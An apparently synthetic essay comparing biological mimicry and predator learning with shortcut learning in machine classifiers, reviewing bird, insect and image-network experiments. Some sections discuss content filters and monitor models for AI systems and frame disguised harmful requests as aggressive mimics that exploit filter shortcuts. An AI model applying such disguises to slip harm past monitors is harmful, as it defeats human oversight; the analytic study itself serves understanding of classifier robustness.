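# Biological mimicry and the deception of machine classifiers

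## Mimics, receivers and machine classifiers

Mimicry is a resemblance that has evolved because an organism mistakes one thing for another. Hoverflies, for example, cannot sting and birds find them good to eat, but many species have the yellow and black colouring of a wasp, and a bird that has already tried a wasp will often leave them alone. The hoverfly is the mimic, which gains from the mistake. The wasp is the model species, which the mimic resembles. The bird is the receiver, which sorts what it sees and acts on the result. A computer program that sorts pictures or messages into classes is a receiver in the same sense, and people fool such programs too, sometimes for research or for gain.

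Mostler showed in 1935 that birds do make this mistake. As Gilbert (2005) recounts in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, he released live insects into a large room where a single bird, either hand-reared or wild-caught, was flying free, and recorded how it responded. Wasp-like hoverflies released within 50 minutes of the wasps were well protected, but the protection faded with time. Hoverflies released before any wasp had no such protection, and the wasps that followed were attacked more than usual, because the birds had learned that banded insects were good to eat. The bands therefore protect a hoverfly only when the bird remembers a wasp.

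That was in an aviary. Edmunds (2008), in *Hoverflies*, points out that proof from the field would require showing that birds kill fewer wasp-like flies than similar undisguised flies, which is hard. Gilbert knew of one set of field experiments, by Dlusskii, who tethered insects in pairs on a table near birds' nests in a forest outside Moscow. These experienced birds usually told the flies from the wasps. Spotted flycatchers even ate *Temnostoma vespiforme*, which Gilbert calls a superb wasp mimic, but refused the wasp it resembles. Occasionally, a bird did refuse a mimic because of an earlier encounter.

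The same fly can deceive one bird and be eaten by another, which is why *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* treats the receiver's perception as central to any account of mimicry. Mimicry depends on how alike the two signals seem to the receiver, even if they look different to us. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, offer two reasons why a capable bird might settle for a rough check. Careful inspection takes time, during which the prey may escape. Learning every insect separately would also be dangerous, because a bird stung by a black and red bumblebee would still treat a black, yellow and white one as possible food. It does better to learn a category from a few shared features, such as high-contrast stripes, even though it will then avoid some harmless flies that have them too. These were proposals, and in 2007 nobody had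 data on how insect-eating birds trade speed against accuracy. Both reasons would apply to any receiver that has to sort quickly.

### Batesian, Müllerian and aggressive mimicry

The wasp-like hoverfly is a Batesian mimic, a term named after Henry Walter Bates, the English naturalist who described such cases among Amazonian butterflies in 1862. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species resembles a harmful one and predators spare it, though usually less reliably once the mimics become common. Many of these resemblances are poor. Biologists call mimicry imperfect when a capable receiver could tell the mimic from the harmful species. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* treats imperfect mimicry as an evolutionary puzzle, since selection ought to have improved either the mimic's resemblance or the receiver's ability to detect it.

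In Müllerian mimicry, all the species that look alike are harmful, as with bees and wasps that have similar warning colours. A predator has to get hurt before it learns to avoid a signal, and species with a common signal share the deaths that occur during this learning, as *Southeast Asian clearwing moths buzz like their model bees* explains. The warning is true, so the predator is not deceived. Biologists cannot tell from looks alone which kind of mimicry is at work. The viceroy butterfly was the classic Batesian mimic of the monarch until, Gilbert notes, tests showed that a viceroy can taste just as bad.

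In aggressive mimicry, a harmful organism resembles a harmless or attractive one and so gets close to its victim. The false cleanerfish, a blenny, looks much like the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, which coral reef fish allow to approach and clean them. The blenny bites pieces out of the fins of fish that expect a cleaning. Fujisawa, Sakai and Kuwamura (2020), in *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins*, followed these blennies by snorkel off two Okinawan islands. Fin bites made up a median of 10 per cent of the small blennies' feeding off Sesoko, where tubeworms and boring clams were plentiful, and 83 per cent off Ishigaki, where both were very rare. The study found only five small blennies at Ishigaki, so the numbers are rough, but the gap is wide. Median success rates were similar, at 50 per cent at Ishigaki and 40 per cent at Sesoko. The disguise apparently worked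 no better at Ishigaki, and the blennies there tried more often because they had less else to eat.

### How a classifier learns, and what it learns by mistake

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. Developers usually train it on labelled examples, such as thousands of emails marked "spam" or "wanted", instead of writing the rules by hand. The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers and labels each email. A training procedure measures how wrong the labels are and adjusts the numbers to make the next round of labels slightly better. After many rounds, the developers test the classifier on emails it was not trained on, then use it on new, unlabelled ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these periods the training stage and the deployment stage in its survey of attacks on machine learning. Many current classifiers are neural networks,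 which pass the input through layers of these adjustable numbers.

Training favours whatever lowers the error on the training examples. If most of the wanted emails in those examples happen to come from one company, the sender's address will tell wanted from unwanted emails nearly as well as the content does, and the classifier may come to depend on it. The address is then a shortcut feature, which separates the classes in the training data but fails when conditions change or someone fakes it.

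Shortcut learning has no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes, but *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one. It splits the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and calls the right answer *y*. In training, *s* helps to predict *y* even when *c* is known, so P(*y* | *c*, *s*) differs from P(*y* | *c*). In deployment the two are equal and *s* adds nothing. A predictor that relies on *s* has learned a shortcut. Wasp stripes fit this definition only loosely, because they still predict stings as long as there are wasps around. Hoverflies make the stripes a less reliable signal, but still a useful one.

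*MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing shortcuts, collects cases from earlier work in which image classifiers rely on an object's texture instead of its shape, or on the background, and text classifiers rely on negation words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a newer example, in robots that take instructions in words. Training pairs each instruction with an irrelevant visual cue, and the test then swaps the cues, so that instruction A appears with cue B. A controller that has learned to follow the cue attempts task B. The swap is needed because, when instruction and cue agree, nobody can tell from the robot's behaviour which of them it follows, just as nobody can tell what a bird is responding to when it refuses a real wasp.

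An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for people to notice, and attackers either calculate it from the network's internal numbers or find it by trial and error. The change can also be visible, and NIST's cases include printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The attacker may exploit a shortcut feature, but such features can also cause errors without an attacker.

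A monitor model is a classifier or language model that screens the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system for harm. A simple example is the content filter in front of a chatbot, which scores each request and blocks those above a cut-off. Similar defences also learn shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) cites earlier work that found position, trigger and domain bias in defences for language models. Roughly, their verdicts depended on where a passage appeared, certain wordings or the subject, rather than on whether the text was an attack.

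### Matching the parties

The three-party scheme carries over from birds to filters without much strain:

| Receiver | Mimic | Model species or its counterpart | Kind of mimicry | What a deceived receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Hoverfly | Wasp | Batesian | Passes up a meal |
| Host bird | Cuckoo egg | The host's own egg | Aggressive | Raises a cuckoo |
| Content filter | Disguised harmful request | Ordinary request | Aggressive | Lets the harm through |

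An attack on a filter is something harmful disguised as harmless, like the cuckoo's egg or the blenny that mimics a cleaner fish. The best-studied mimics in biology are Batesian mimics such as hoverflies, which are harmless but resemble harmful species. The difference matters because a receiver's caution has opposite effects on the two kinds of mimic. A bird that refuses anything faintly wasp-like protects even a poor hoverfly mimic, whereas a filter that blocks anything faintly suspicious stops poorly disguised attacks, though it also rejects ordinary requests. Results about Batesian mimics therefore cannot simply be applied to filters without first working out whether accepting something harmful or rejecting something harmless is the worse mistake for the receiver.

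### Blind search and continued learning

Even if the parties are correctly matched, the analogy could fail if their disguises arise in different ways. A hoverfly's bands evolve without design. Offspring vary at random, birds eat some and miss others, and the survivors pass on their patterns. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) describe a computer version of this process called a genetic algorithm. It scores every candidate in a population, keeps the best, replaces the rest with randomly altered copies, and repeats.

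An attacker can often do better than blind variation. In what NIST calls a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system and can calculate which change to the input will change the classifier's answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks are closer to evolution, although a query can take a fraction of a second and a generation of hoverflies takes at least weeks. The attacker can also develop a disguise on a different network and then use it against the target. If biological mimics exploit only the weaknesses that blind variation can reach, they may be a poor guide to those an attacker can find by calculation.

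Blind variation can still produce a deception that works on a whole class of receivers. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) describes a predatory relative of the crickets that lures male cicadas by imitating the wing-flick replies of receptive females. It replies effectively even to the songs of many cicada species that it has never encountered. Marshall and Hill propose that it exploits design elements common to the duets of many singing insects.

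Animal receivers also differ from machine classifiers because they keep learning. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) fixed printed insects to the lids of feeding dishes for wild great tits in a wood at Cambridge, with a mealworm under each fly and nothing under the wasps. They then added forms intermediate between fly and wasp, all with mealworms. The birds began with the least wasp-like ones, but after about ten days they distinguished every mimic from the wasp, including those that were three-quarters wasp. These birds lost only a little time when they made a mistake, so they could experiment more freely than birds facing real stings.

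A deployed classifier often stays fixed between updates, so a disguise that gets past it once will keep working until the next update, and will work on every copy. Chittka and Osorio predict that predators with different histories form different categories. If so, a disguise that deceives one bird may not deceive another. But developers can update all copies of a classifier at once, whereas every summer there are young birds that have never encountered a wasp.

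Biology gives people who build or attack classifiers at least a vocabulary, which security researchers adopted years ago. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tests a "mimicry attack" in which a malicious PDF file takes on the features of a benign one. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) borrows both the word and the idea that mimics often copy only a few features, as the mimic octopus copies a sea snake's banding but not its shape. Two other papers go further. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* treats deceptive mimicry as a single kind of game in natural and artificial worlds, and *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (2018) derives a formal correspondence between how certain molecules confuse cells and how adversarial examples confuse neural networks.

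A shared formalism does not by itself show that the biology can predict which features a classifier will rely on too heavily. The biology may only supply a vocabulary for describing the failure afterwards. To predict the failure, researchers would have to use the biology to identify the feature before testing the classifier, based on its training examples, how serious each of its two kinds of error is, and the share of mimics among the cases it has to classify.

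## Hoverflies and wasps: which features birds rely on

Hoverflies are a natural test of such a prediction because many of them have a wasp's bands but otherwise look little like wasps, even though selection should have improved the resemblance. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, regard such mimics as a challenge to the theory of mimicry and to accounts of natural selection in general.

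There are many explanations for why some hoverflies resemble wasps only roughly. A rough resemblance may serve the fly better than a close one, for instance because it resembles two kinds of wasp at once. Or selection may weaken once the resemblance is good enough, either because predators cannot see the remaining differences or because they gain too little by acting on them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which features birds look at.

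### What pigeons peck at

In *Imperfect Mimicry*, Dittrich, Gilbert and colleagues (1993) used pigeons rather than people to judge how closely hoverflies resemble wasps. They showed the birds photographs of wasps and of flies that look nothing like wasps. Some pigeons got food for pecking at the wasps, others for pecking at the flies. Once the birds had learned this, the researchers added pictures of 11 hoverfly species and counted the pecks. Pigeons trained to peck at wasps should peck more at the hoverflies that look more wasp-like to them.

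The pigeons ranked the hoverflies much as people do, except that they treated the two most common species, which look like poor mimics to us, as very similar to wasps. A small increase in similarity, which the team measured by image processing, could also produce a large increase in pecking. Dittrich and colleagues suggested that these two species exploit either some constraint in how birds see or learn, or some key feature by which birds recognise a wasp, but they could not tell which.

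Photographs are poorly suited to testing birds because film and video reproduce colours for human vision, which differs from a bird's, and flat images give fewer clues to an insect's shape. Green, Gentle and colleagues (1999), in *Conditioning pigeons to discriminate naturally lit insect specimens*, therefore put real pinned insects on a turntable in daylight, under a pecking key that let ultraviolet through. Of the five pigeons that reached the discrimination task, three learned it. All three pecked at four hoverfly species at rates between those for flies and those for wasps. They ranked the insects in a very similar order, but the ranking included the wasps and flies, on which training had almost guaranteed agreement. *Scaeva pyrastri* was the least wasp-like hoverfly, as it had been in the photographs.

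That is some reassurance about the photographs, but it comes from only three birds. The four species also did not include *Episyrphus balteatus*, which humans consider a poor mimic but the pigeons in the photograph experiments had found wasp-like, so the surprising part of the earlier result was not tested.

### A reverse-engineered predator

In *The key mimetic features of hoverflies through avian eyes*, Bain, Rashed and colleagues (2007) went back to the original photographs to find out which features the pigeons had used. They built a "reverse-engineered predator", a program that predicts the peck rate from an insect's measurements.

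They first measured 17 features in each picture. Five were the length or width of a body part (antennae, head, thorax, abdomen and wings) divided by body length. Two were counts of coloured stripes and patches, and one was the main colour of those markings. Six were the average and spread of red, green and blue over the abdomen. The last three were the curve of the abdomen, the transparency of the wings, and whether the insect had a wasp's narrow waist.

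The program has two parts. A small neural network takes some or all of the measurements and outputs the probability that the insect is a wasp, and a formula converts this probability into a peck rate. Like the pigeons, the network was trained only on wasps and plain flies, 80 pictures in all, and was not shown hoverflies until the test. The team had no list of which pictures the pigeons had seen in each experiment, so they drew ten different training sets and averaged the results.

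A genetic algorithm chose the features. Each of its 200 candidates was a string of 55 zeros and ones that specified which features to use, how to build the network and how to set the conversion formula. For each candidate, the computer trained the network, ran it on the other 163 pictures, and averaged the predicted peck rates for wasps, for plain flies and for each of the 11 hoverfly species. It then compared these 13 averages with what the pigeons had done and gave the candidate a score:

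fitness = −SSE − ω × (number of features used)

SSE is the sum of the 13 squared differences between predicted and observed peck rates, and ω is the penalty for each feature. At ω = 100, a feature is worth including only if it lowers the SSE by more than 100. Correcting the prediction for one species from ten pecks off to exactly right would lower it by 100. Bain and colleagues included the penalty because animals can process only a limited amount of information. They tried values of 1, 10 and 100, and ran the search 50 times at each.

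The fit was close, as measured by R², where 1 would be a perfect match. For the pigeons rewarded for wasps, R² was 0.93 or 0.94 at every charge. For those rewarded for flies, it was 0.89 at the two lower charges and 0.79 at the highest.

The two groups of pigeons seem to have relied on different features. For the wasp-rewarded birds, the searches most often kept the number of stripes, the number of patches, the colour of these markings and the spread of red over the abdomen, which reflects the pattern's contrast. For the fly-rewarded birds, the searches also kept marking colour and contrast, but antennal length, head width and the waist became much more important. Both groups had learned to separate the same two kinds of insect, so in principle either set of features would have worked for either task. Bain and colleagues suggest that pigeons connect a reward more readily with the presence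 of something than with its absence. A rule such as "peck when the head is wide" would then be easier to learn than "peck when there are no stripes".

The close fit overstates how well the method works, however. The algorithm picked features and settings that reproduced 13 numbers, and a flexible program can do that even if pigeons rely on different features. A harder test is to leave out one group of insects, fit the program to the rest, and predict the value for the missing group. R² then fell to 0.56 without *Helophilus pendulus*, a hoverfly with only one picture, and to 0.30 with it. Chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the second about one time in 18. Features also vary together in real insects, so even if the program keeps antennal length, the pigeon may have been using another feature that varies with it.

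The program also passed a check on measurements of nine *Episyrphus balteatus* specimens that had not been used in the fitting. It rated the species more wasp-like than any of the other hoverflies, for both groups of pigeons. The antennae are clearly those of a fly, but the colour, patches and contrast outweighed them. If birds behave like this in the wild, short antennae do a hoverfly little harm, and there is little selection pressure to change them.

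### Overshadowing

*Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry* (Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues, 2014) offers a possible reason why a bird would ignore antennae that give a hoverfly away. It starts from the idea that predators learn about some prey traits, the salient ones, more readily than others. Salient traits overshadow the rest, which are then under little or no selection to match the model species.

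Overshadowing is an old finding in the psychology of learning, and the textbook account of it is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. After each trial, the strength *V* of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here α is the salience of that cue, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the learner's error, which all the cues share. Suppose that yellow is four times as salient as a narrow waist and that both always come with a sting. Learning stops when their combined strength reaches λ, and by then yellow has four-fifths of it and the waist one-fifth. If the waist had been the only cue, it would have ended up with all of it. The bird can see the waist but learns little about it, because yellow already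 predicts most of the sting.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the idea with blue tits and artificial prey that had a colour, a pattern and a shape. Colour was the most salient of the three. Other experiments had similar results. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory* (2024), great tits learned to tell good prey from bad when the two differed in both colour and pattern. Four weeks later, birds shown only the colour did as well as birds shown the original prey, while birds shown only the pattern did worse.

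A trait's salience can change, however. *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* describes an experiment in which blue tits learned about unrewarded prey that were both black and blue. The researchers could change the relative salience of the two colours, and in one treatment the birds treated them as about equally salient. Which cues an animal uses can also depend on the outcome. In Kikuchi and Dornhaus's *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry* (2018), bumblebees ignored other cues when blue was paired with sugar, but not when it was paired with something aversive. The pigeons similarly appeared to use different features depending on which insect brought the food.

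### Printed insects

Taylor and colleagues made models of insects that don't exist in nature, such as one exactly halfway between a fly and a wasp, and one with a wasp's colours but otherwise a fly's features. They photographed insects from 36 angles, turned the photographs into 3D images, blended fly into wasp in steps and printed the results in coloured plastic.

Some of these went to the Cambridge great tits from the previous section, which learned to tell every intermediate form from the wasp. The birds had no aversion to wasps at first. On the first day of training, wasps made up 53 per cent of the first 15 dishes opened at each feeder, and flies 47 per cent. It was winter, so the birds had probably not met a wasp for months. After three weeks of finding mealworms only under flies, the figure for flies was 88 per cent. Chittka and Osorio had noted that some predators have an inborn bias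 against stripes, but that it is usually weak and learning easily overrides it.

The team used three series of forms, all ending at the common wasp. One started from a plain fly, one from the middling mimic *Syrphus ribesii*, and one from *Chrysotoxum*, a good mimic. Each feeder had 49 dishes, 17 of them with wasps, and the analysis covered 3,071 presentations at three feeders. The best forms look more like a wasp to us than any living hoverfly does, but the birds still opened them before the wasps. So great tits can tell good hoverfly mimics from wasps, at least when they have weeks to learn and can compare the insects side by side.

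The experiment reveals less about which features the birds used, because shape, colour, pattern and size all changed together along each series. A bird that attended to colour alone could have done just as well. To separate the four traits, Taylor and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks in a laboratory with printed insects in which each trait varied independently. Each trait could match the fly *Tachina fera*, match the wasp or lie halfway between. The insects had 31 combinations of traits, such as a wasp's colours on a fly's body.

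The chicks first learned to choose the fly, which had a mealworm under it, over the wasp, which had none. Thirty chicks chose correctly in at least 13 of 16 presentations and moved on to the test, and the other 12 were left out. In the test, the chicks saw one insect at a time. They opened every dish, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated before pecking. The median chick took 0.86 seconds to peck at a fly and 1.28 seconds to peck at a wasp. A chick that mistook a mimic for a wasp should hesitate in the same way.

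Colour had the clearest effect on the delays in the 910 presentations of new combinations. The team compared many statistical models of the delays, and the five best all included a separate effect of colour. Four of the five also included size, even though the fly was only two millimetres longer than the wasp. Pattern and shape had weaker effects.

Some of the accounts that the team compared assumed strict overshadowing, in which the chick ignores a trait unless a more important one already resembles the wasp. Four of the five best accounts included size. It followed this rule in one of them, and in the other three it added its own delay whatever the colour. The chicks therefore seem to have given the features unequal weights, but not to have ignored size when the colour was unlike the wasp's. Other reasons for caution are that the hesitations lasted fractions of a second, the only penalty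 for a mistake was an empty dish, and the experimenters knew which insect they were timing. Taylor and colleagues reply to the first point that, in the wild, a fraction of a second can decide whether the prey escapes.

They also tested whether a poor mimic might gain by resembling two wasps at once. They printed a series of forms that ran from the common wasp to *Argogorytes mystaceus*, a solitary wasp that is also black and yellow, and extended beyond each. A form halfway between the two wasps and a form equally far out on the other side of the common wasp are both 50 units from the nearest wasp, but only the halfway form is also close to the second. If resembling both wasps helped, the halfway form should have had more protection, but it did not over 5,987 presentations at six feeders in the wood. Protection fell with distance from the nearest wasp, whether the birds had learned to avoid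 one wasp or both.

All these birds foraged in one wood and saw all the insects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rule out a benefit where some birds know one wasp and other birds know the other.

### When there are too many kinds of prey

The great tits discriminated less sharply in the two-wasp experiment than in the earlier one, even between the plain fly and the common wasp, which appeared in both. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the birds stopped trying because so many similar forms made the task hard. Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues had already studied this effect in a computer game with 45 human volunteers as the predators (*Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, 2019).

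Each player saw a grid of 36 prey, half good and half bad, and could attack up to 18. Attacking a bad one lost the player twice as much life as attacking a good one gained. Every prey had a colour and a shape. One of these, say shape, was completely reliable for telling good prey from bad. The other, say colour, had only two values and was right 78 per cent of the time. After this training round, the players faced a new grid without feedback, which tested what they had learned.

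With two shapes and two colours, they used shape almost exclusively. A good shape multiplied the odds of attack by about 29, and a good colour by only 1.3. With four shapes, they relied on shape significantly less. With eight, they relied more on colour, although it was wrong more than a fifth of the time and shape was never wrong. Increasing the number of shapes had made colour a shortcut feature, even though colour itself had not changed.

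This is partly because eighteen attacks give just over two examples of each of the eight shapes, but about nine of each colour. A crude feature with few values is quicker to learn, and a player with a limited number of attacks may do better to rely on it. When one good and one bad shape were much more common than the other six, players went back to relying more on shape. They mainly attacked the common good shape and left the others alone. With four shapes, making some more common had no such effect.

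People learn faster than most animals and played for only a few minutes, so it would help to see the same result in birds, but the evidence there is thin. In *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, Szabó, Váňová and colleagues (2025) tested 36 wild-caught great tits with photographs of spiders that mimic ants. They trained one group to avoid only black ants and the other to avoid both black ants and black-and-reddish ones. Four birds, all from the black-ant group, failed to learn and were dropped from the experiment. If variety broadens a predator's categories, the birds trained on more varied ants should have avoided more of the spiders, but overall they did not.

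On the first day, they did avoid one spider, *Micaria sociabilis*, more than the other birds did. It has a poor ant shape but reddish colouring. This was one clear difference among eight species and had weakened to a tendency by the second day, so it is not strong evidence. It is still what we would expect from overshadowing, because birds that had learned that some ants are reddish could let the right colour make up for the wrong shape, while birds that had met only black ants had no such association.

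### Different predators, different requirements

Hoverflies have several kinds of predator, and a disguise that fools a mantis may not fool a bird. According to the multiple-predators explanation of imperfect mimicry, a mimic's appearance reflects all the animals that hunt it, so poor mimics can persist where much of the danger comes from predators that are easily fooled. Mimicry can also put an animal at risk, as with the ant-like spiders cited by Szabó and colleagues, which are safe from predators that avoid ants but may fall victim to those that specialise in eating ants.

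Taylor and colleagues compared several predators using the same series of printed insects, which ranged from a plain fly to the common wasp. Food rewards were hard to arrange for the mantises and spiders, so the team prodded them with a printed wasp on a rod. The mantises and jumping spiders had six training sessions with flies and wasps. The crab spiders, which the team caught in Portugal and could not keep for long, were only prodded. The table gives the minimum share of wasp a form needed for each predator to treat it much like the wasp itself.

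| Predator | Animals in the test | Lesson about wasps | Share of wasp needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tit | Ten tagged regular visitors, and others without tags | No food | More than 75% |
| Jumping spider | 9 | A prod | 75% |
| Praying mantis | 8 | A prod | 50% |
| Crab spider | 50, each tested once | A prod | About 50%, less clearly |

A half-wasp that every great tit would learn to eat was therefore safe enough from a mantis. Eyesight may be part of the reason, since jumping spiders see sharply and mantises have limited colour vision. But birds that chose a wasp only lost a little time, while the other animals were prodded, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of eyesight from the effect of the punishment. The team also measured the responses differently, timing the mantises, which attacked everything, and counting approaches and other signs of interest in the spiders, which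 seldom attacked.

Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, offer a general reason to expect such differences. They distinguish deceptions that faithfully copy another animal from those that exploit a perceiver's shortcuts, and suggest that the second kind must be tailored more closely to a particular perceiver. By that reasoning, a near-perfect wasp mimic should fool almost any predator that avoids wasps, while a fly with just the bands should fool only those that judge by the bands.

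### Cannot tell, or does not bother

A bird may pass up a poor mimic for any of three reasons, which look the same to a distant observer. It may be unable to see the difference between the mimic and its model. It may see the difference but never have learned that it matters, a point Taylor et al. (2017) make about traits that a predator clearly perceives but overlooks. Or it may know the difference but find that checking is not worth the effort.

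Different things would change a predator's behaviour in each case. Better incentives will not make a mantis use colour, because it has no colour vision. A bird that has never learned about antennae needs experience in which they matter, such as a run of banded flies that turn out to be food. A bird that already knows about antennae needs a reason to look at them, such as hunger or less to fear from a mistake. A later section covers these incentives.

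The great tits provide the best evidence that birds' mistakes are often not due to a lack of ability. In the first wild experiment, they distinguished even the three-quarter wasps from the wasp. The following winter, in the same wood and with five of the same tagged birds among the regulars, they distinguished a plain fly from a wasp less well than before. Motivation may not fully explain the decline, because some of the birds were new and cold weather had interrupted the training. But the decline is hard to explain by what great tits are able to see.

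A deployed classifier can't look harder one day than the next, as a great tit can, unless its developers build in that ability. The counterpart to the bird's motive is in the classifier's training. The rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed for animal learning has the same form as a standard way of training a simple one-layer network, in which one shared error corrects the weight given to every input feature. Once the network can separate nearly all the training pictures by their yellow bands, little error remains, so the weight given to the antennae changes little after that. Training deeper networks is more complicated, but it also depends on the remaining error.

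This suggests the hypothesis that a machine learner will rely too heavily on any feature that is salient to it and sufficient for the distinctions it was trained to make. The pigeons had to separate wasps only from plain flies, not striped ones, so stripes were sufficient. Bain and colleagues mention a result from Rashed's doctoral thesis that fits this hypothesis. A neural network was far better at recognising hoverflies as flies when its training had included hoverflies, so the measurements already contained the information it needed.

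The hypothesis can be tested. A researcher would use the training examples to list the features that separate the classes and rank them by salience. The hypothesis predicts that a disguise copying only the most salient feature will succeed, while one copying only a less salient feature will fail. Adding training examples in which the most salient feature is misleading should then make the classifier rely more on the others. If the classifier does not improve, the more likely explanation is that it cannot detect the other features at all, as when a picture is too blurred to show antennae.

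The salience ranking has to be measured independently of the failure it is meant to predict. If "salient" just means whatever the classifier turned out to use, no result could disprove the hypothesis. One could measure salience for a chick by teaching it with one feature at a time and counting the trials it needs, and for a network by training a fresh copy on each feature alone and measuring how quickly the error falls. The two rankings may differ, since a feature that a bird hardly notices may be the first one a network learns. Colour came first for the chicks, but image networks often rely more on texture than on shape.

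## Image classifiers tested on bee mimics and owl-eyed moths

If the hypothesis is right, a classifier trained on bees and ordinary insects should classify a fly as a bee if the fly copies whatever features separate the two groups and no such flies were in the training data. Bhuiyan, Carney and Chellappan (2022) ran a similar test in *Artificial intelligence versus natural selection* to find out whether insects that evolved to fool predators would also fool a network.

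### A bee classifier with no mimics in its training

The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife. Bhuiyan and colleagues started with VGG16, an image network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further to separate bees from other insects, using most of a set of 3,029 bee and 2,943 non-bee pictures and keeping a fifth for testing. The non-bees included cockroaches, grasshoppers, dragonflies, butterflies, beetles and flies, but no mimics.

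They trained one version on colour pictures, one on greyscale and one on both, and tested each on colour and greyscale pictures. The best result on ordinary test photographs was 92 per cent correct. They then tried 12 groups of mimics and related insects, with 30 photographs in each, for which the right answer was always "not a bee". The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the six combinations of training and test.

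| Insects | Bee mimics | Wasp mimics | Non-mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber flies | 18 | – | – |
| Hoverflies | 21 | 39 | – |
| Tachinid flies | 22 | 72 | 69 |
| Bee flies | 33 | – | – |
| Scarab beetles | 44 | – | 83 |
| Moths and butterflies | 54 | 72 | 96 |

The network scored 18 per cent on the robber flies and 96 per cent on the non-mimetic moths and butterflies, but this gap overstates the effect of mimicry because it compares flies with moths and butterflies. The network labelled almost a third of the non-mimetic tachinid flies as bees, so it was poor at classifying flies in general. In a fairer comparison, between mimics and non-mimics of the same kind, the mimics still scored 38 to 47 points lower.

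Thirty photographs is also a small sample, in which each photograph is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over six tests doesn't help much, because all six used the same insects. The scores for robber flies, hoverflies and bee-mimicking tachinids differ by about one photograph, which is too little to support Bhuiyan and colleagues' view that the robber flies are the best mimics. A second classifier, described below, separates the robber flies more clearly from the rest, but all the robber flies belonged to three species of a single genus. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that robber flies are better mimics because they hunt bees and may use the disguise to approach them as well as to deter predators, but this hunting advantage is an assumption.

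### Colour, greyscale and activation maps

The version of the network trained in colour correctly rejected 47 of the 180 bee mimics in colour photographs and 75 in greyscale copies of the same photographs. Its score rose for all six groups of bee mimics but stayed at 69 for the 90 non-mimics, so colour was part of the disguise. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 85 to 80 per cent, so the network may also have begun to reject real bees.

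Training without colour hardly helped. The version trained and tested in greyscale rejected only 54 of the 180 mimics. If colour had merely overshadowed better features, removing it should have let the network learn them. Instead, the network probably learned more about fur and bands, which the mimics also copy.

Bhuiyan and colleagues used class activation maps to find out which parts of an insect influenced its classification. A network like VGG16 scans a picture for small patterns, and its last scanning layer records where each pattern occurs. The map combines these records, giving more weight to patterns that count towards the chosen class, and shows the regions that contributed most in red. In one photograph of a honey bee and one of a drone fly, a hoverfly that mimics it, the red regions were on the wings and the markings of the abdomen. Most maps highlighted the insect and not the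 background, which is some evidence that the network had not simply learned which flowers bees visit.

In the maps for *Trichius* beetles that the network misclassified as bees, the red often fell on the hairy thorax or on the hard wing cases, whose gold and black bands resemble a bee's abdomen. Neither bees nor flies have such wing cases, so in those cases the network was relying on the part that identifies the insect as a beetle. The maps show where the important regions are, but not which property of the wing cases mattered. They are also coarse, because VGG16's last scanning layer divides the picture into only 14 by 14 cells, too few to single out an antenna.

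Bhuiyan and colleagues nevertheless used these maps to try to separate colour from pattern. The maps highlighted the wing cases in 10 of 21 beetles misclassified in colour (48 per cent) and in 7 of 16 misclassified in greyscale (44 per cent). The team attributed the 44 per cent to pattern and the remaining 4 percentage points to colour, but a single photograph would change either figure by more than that. Such a small role for colour also fits poorly with their finding that removing it raised accuracy for these beetles from 23 to 43 per cent. A more direct test would be to paint out the bands and see whether the classification changes.

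### Bumble bees against other bees

The second classifier appears to do much better. Bhuiyan and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a much deeper network, on 1,554 photographs of bumble bees and 1,475 of other bees. It correctly labelled 98 per cent of the bee-mimicking hoverflies as "not a bumble bee", whereas the first classifier had correctly rejected 21 per cent.

In training, the network's examples of "not a bumble bee" were all other bees. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that it did well on hoverflies because they mimic honey bees. If so, it could mistake a hoverfly such as the drone fly for a honey bee and still be marked correct. Its accuracy was lowest on robber flies, which resemble bumble bees, at 47 per cent.

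The network, the training contrast and what counted as a correct answer all changed between the two tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Training both networks on both tasks would separate the effects of the first two. Adding a third class for insects that are not bees would show whether the classifier had recognised the hoverflies as flies or merely labelled them honey bees.

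In this task, the colours that had helped bee mimics deceive the first classifier helped the second one reject them. It got 164 of the 180 mimics right when trained and tested in colour, but only 114 in greyscale. This would be expected if a feature's usefulness depends on the classes in the training data, and it is a reason not to describe colour as a general weakness of image networks.

### Training on look-alikes

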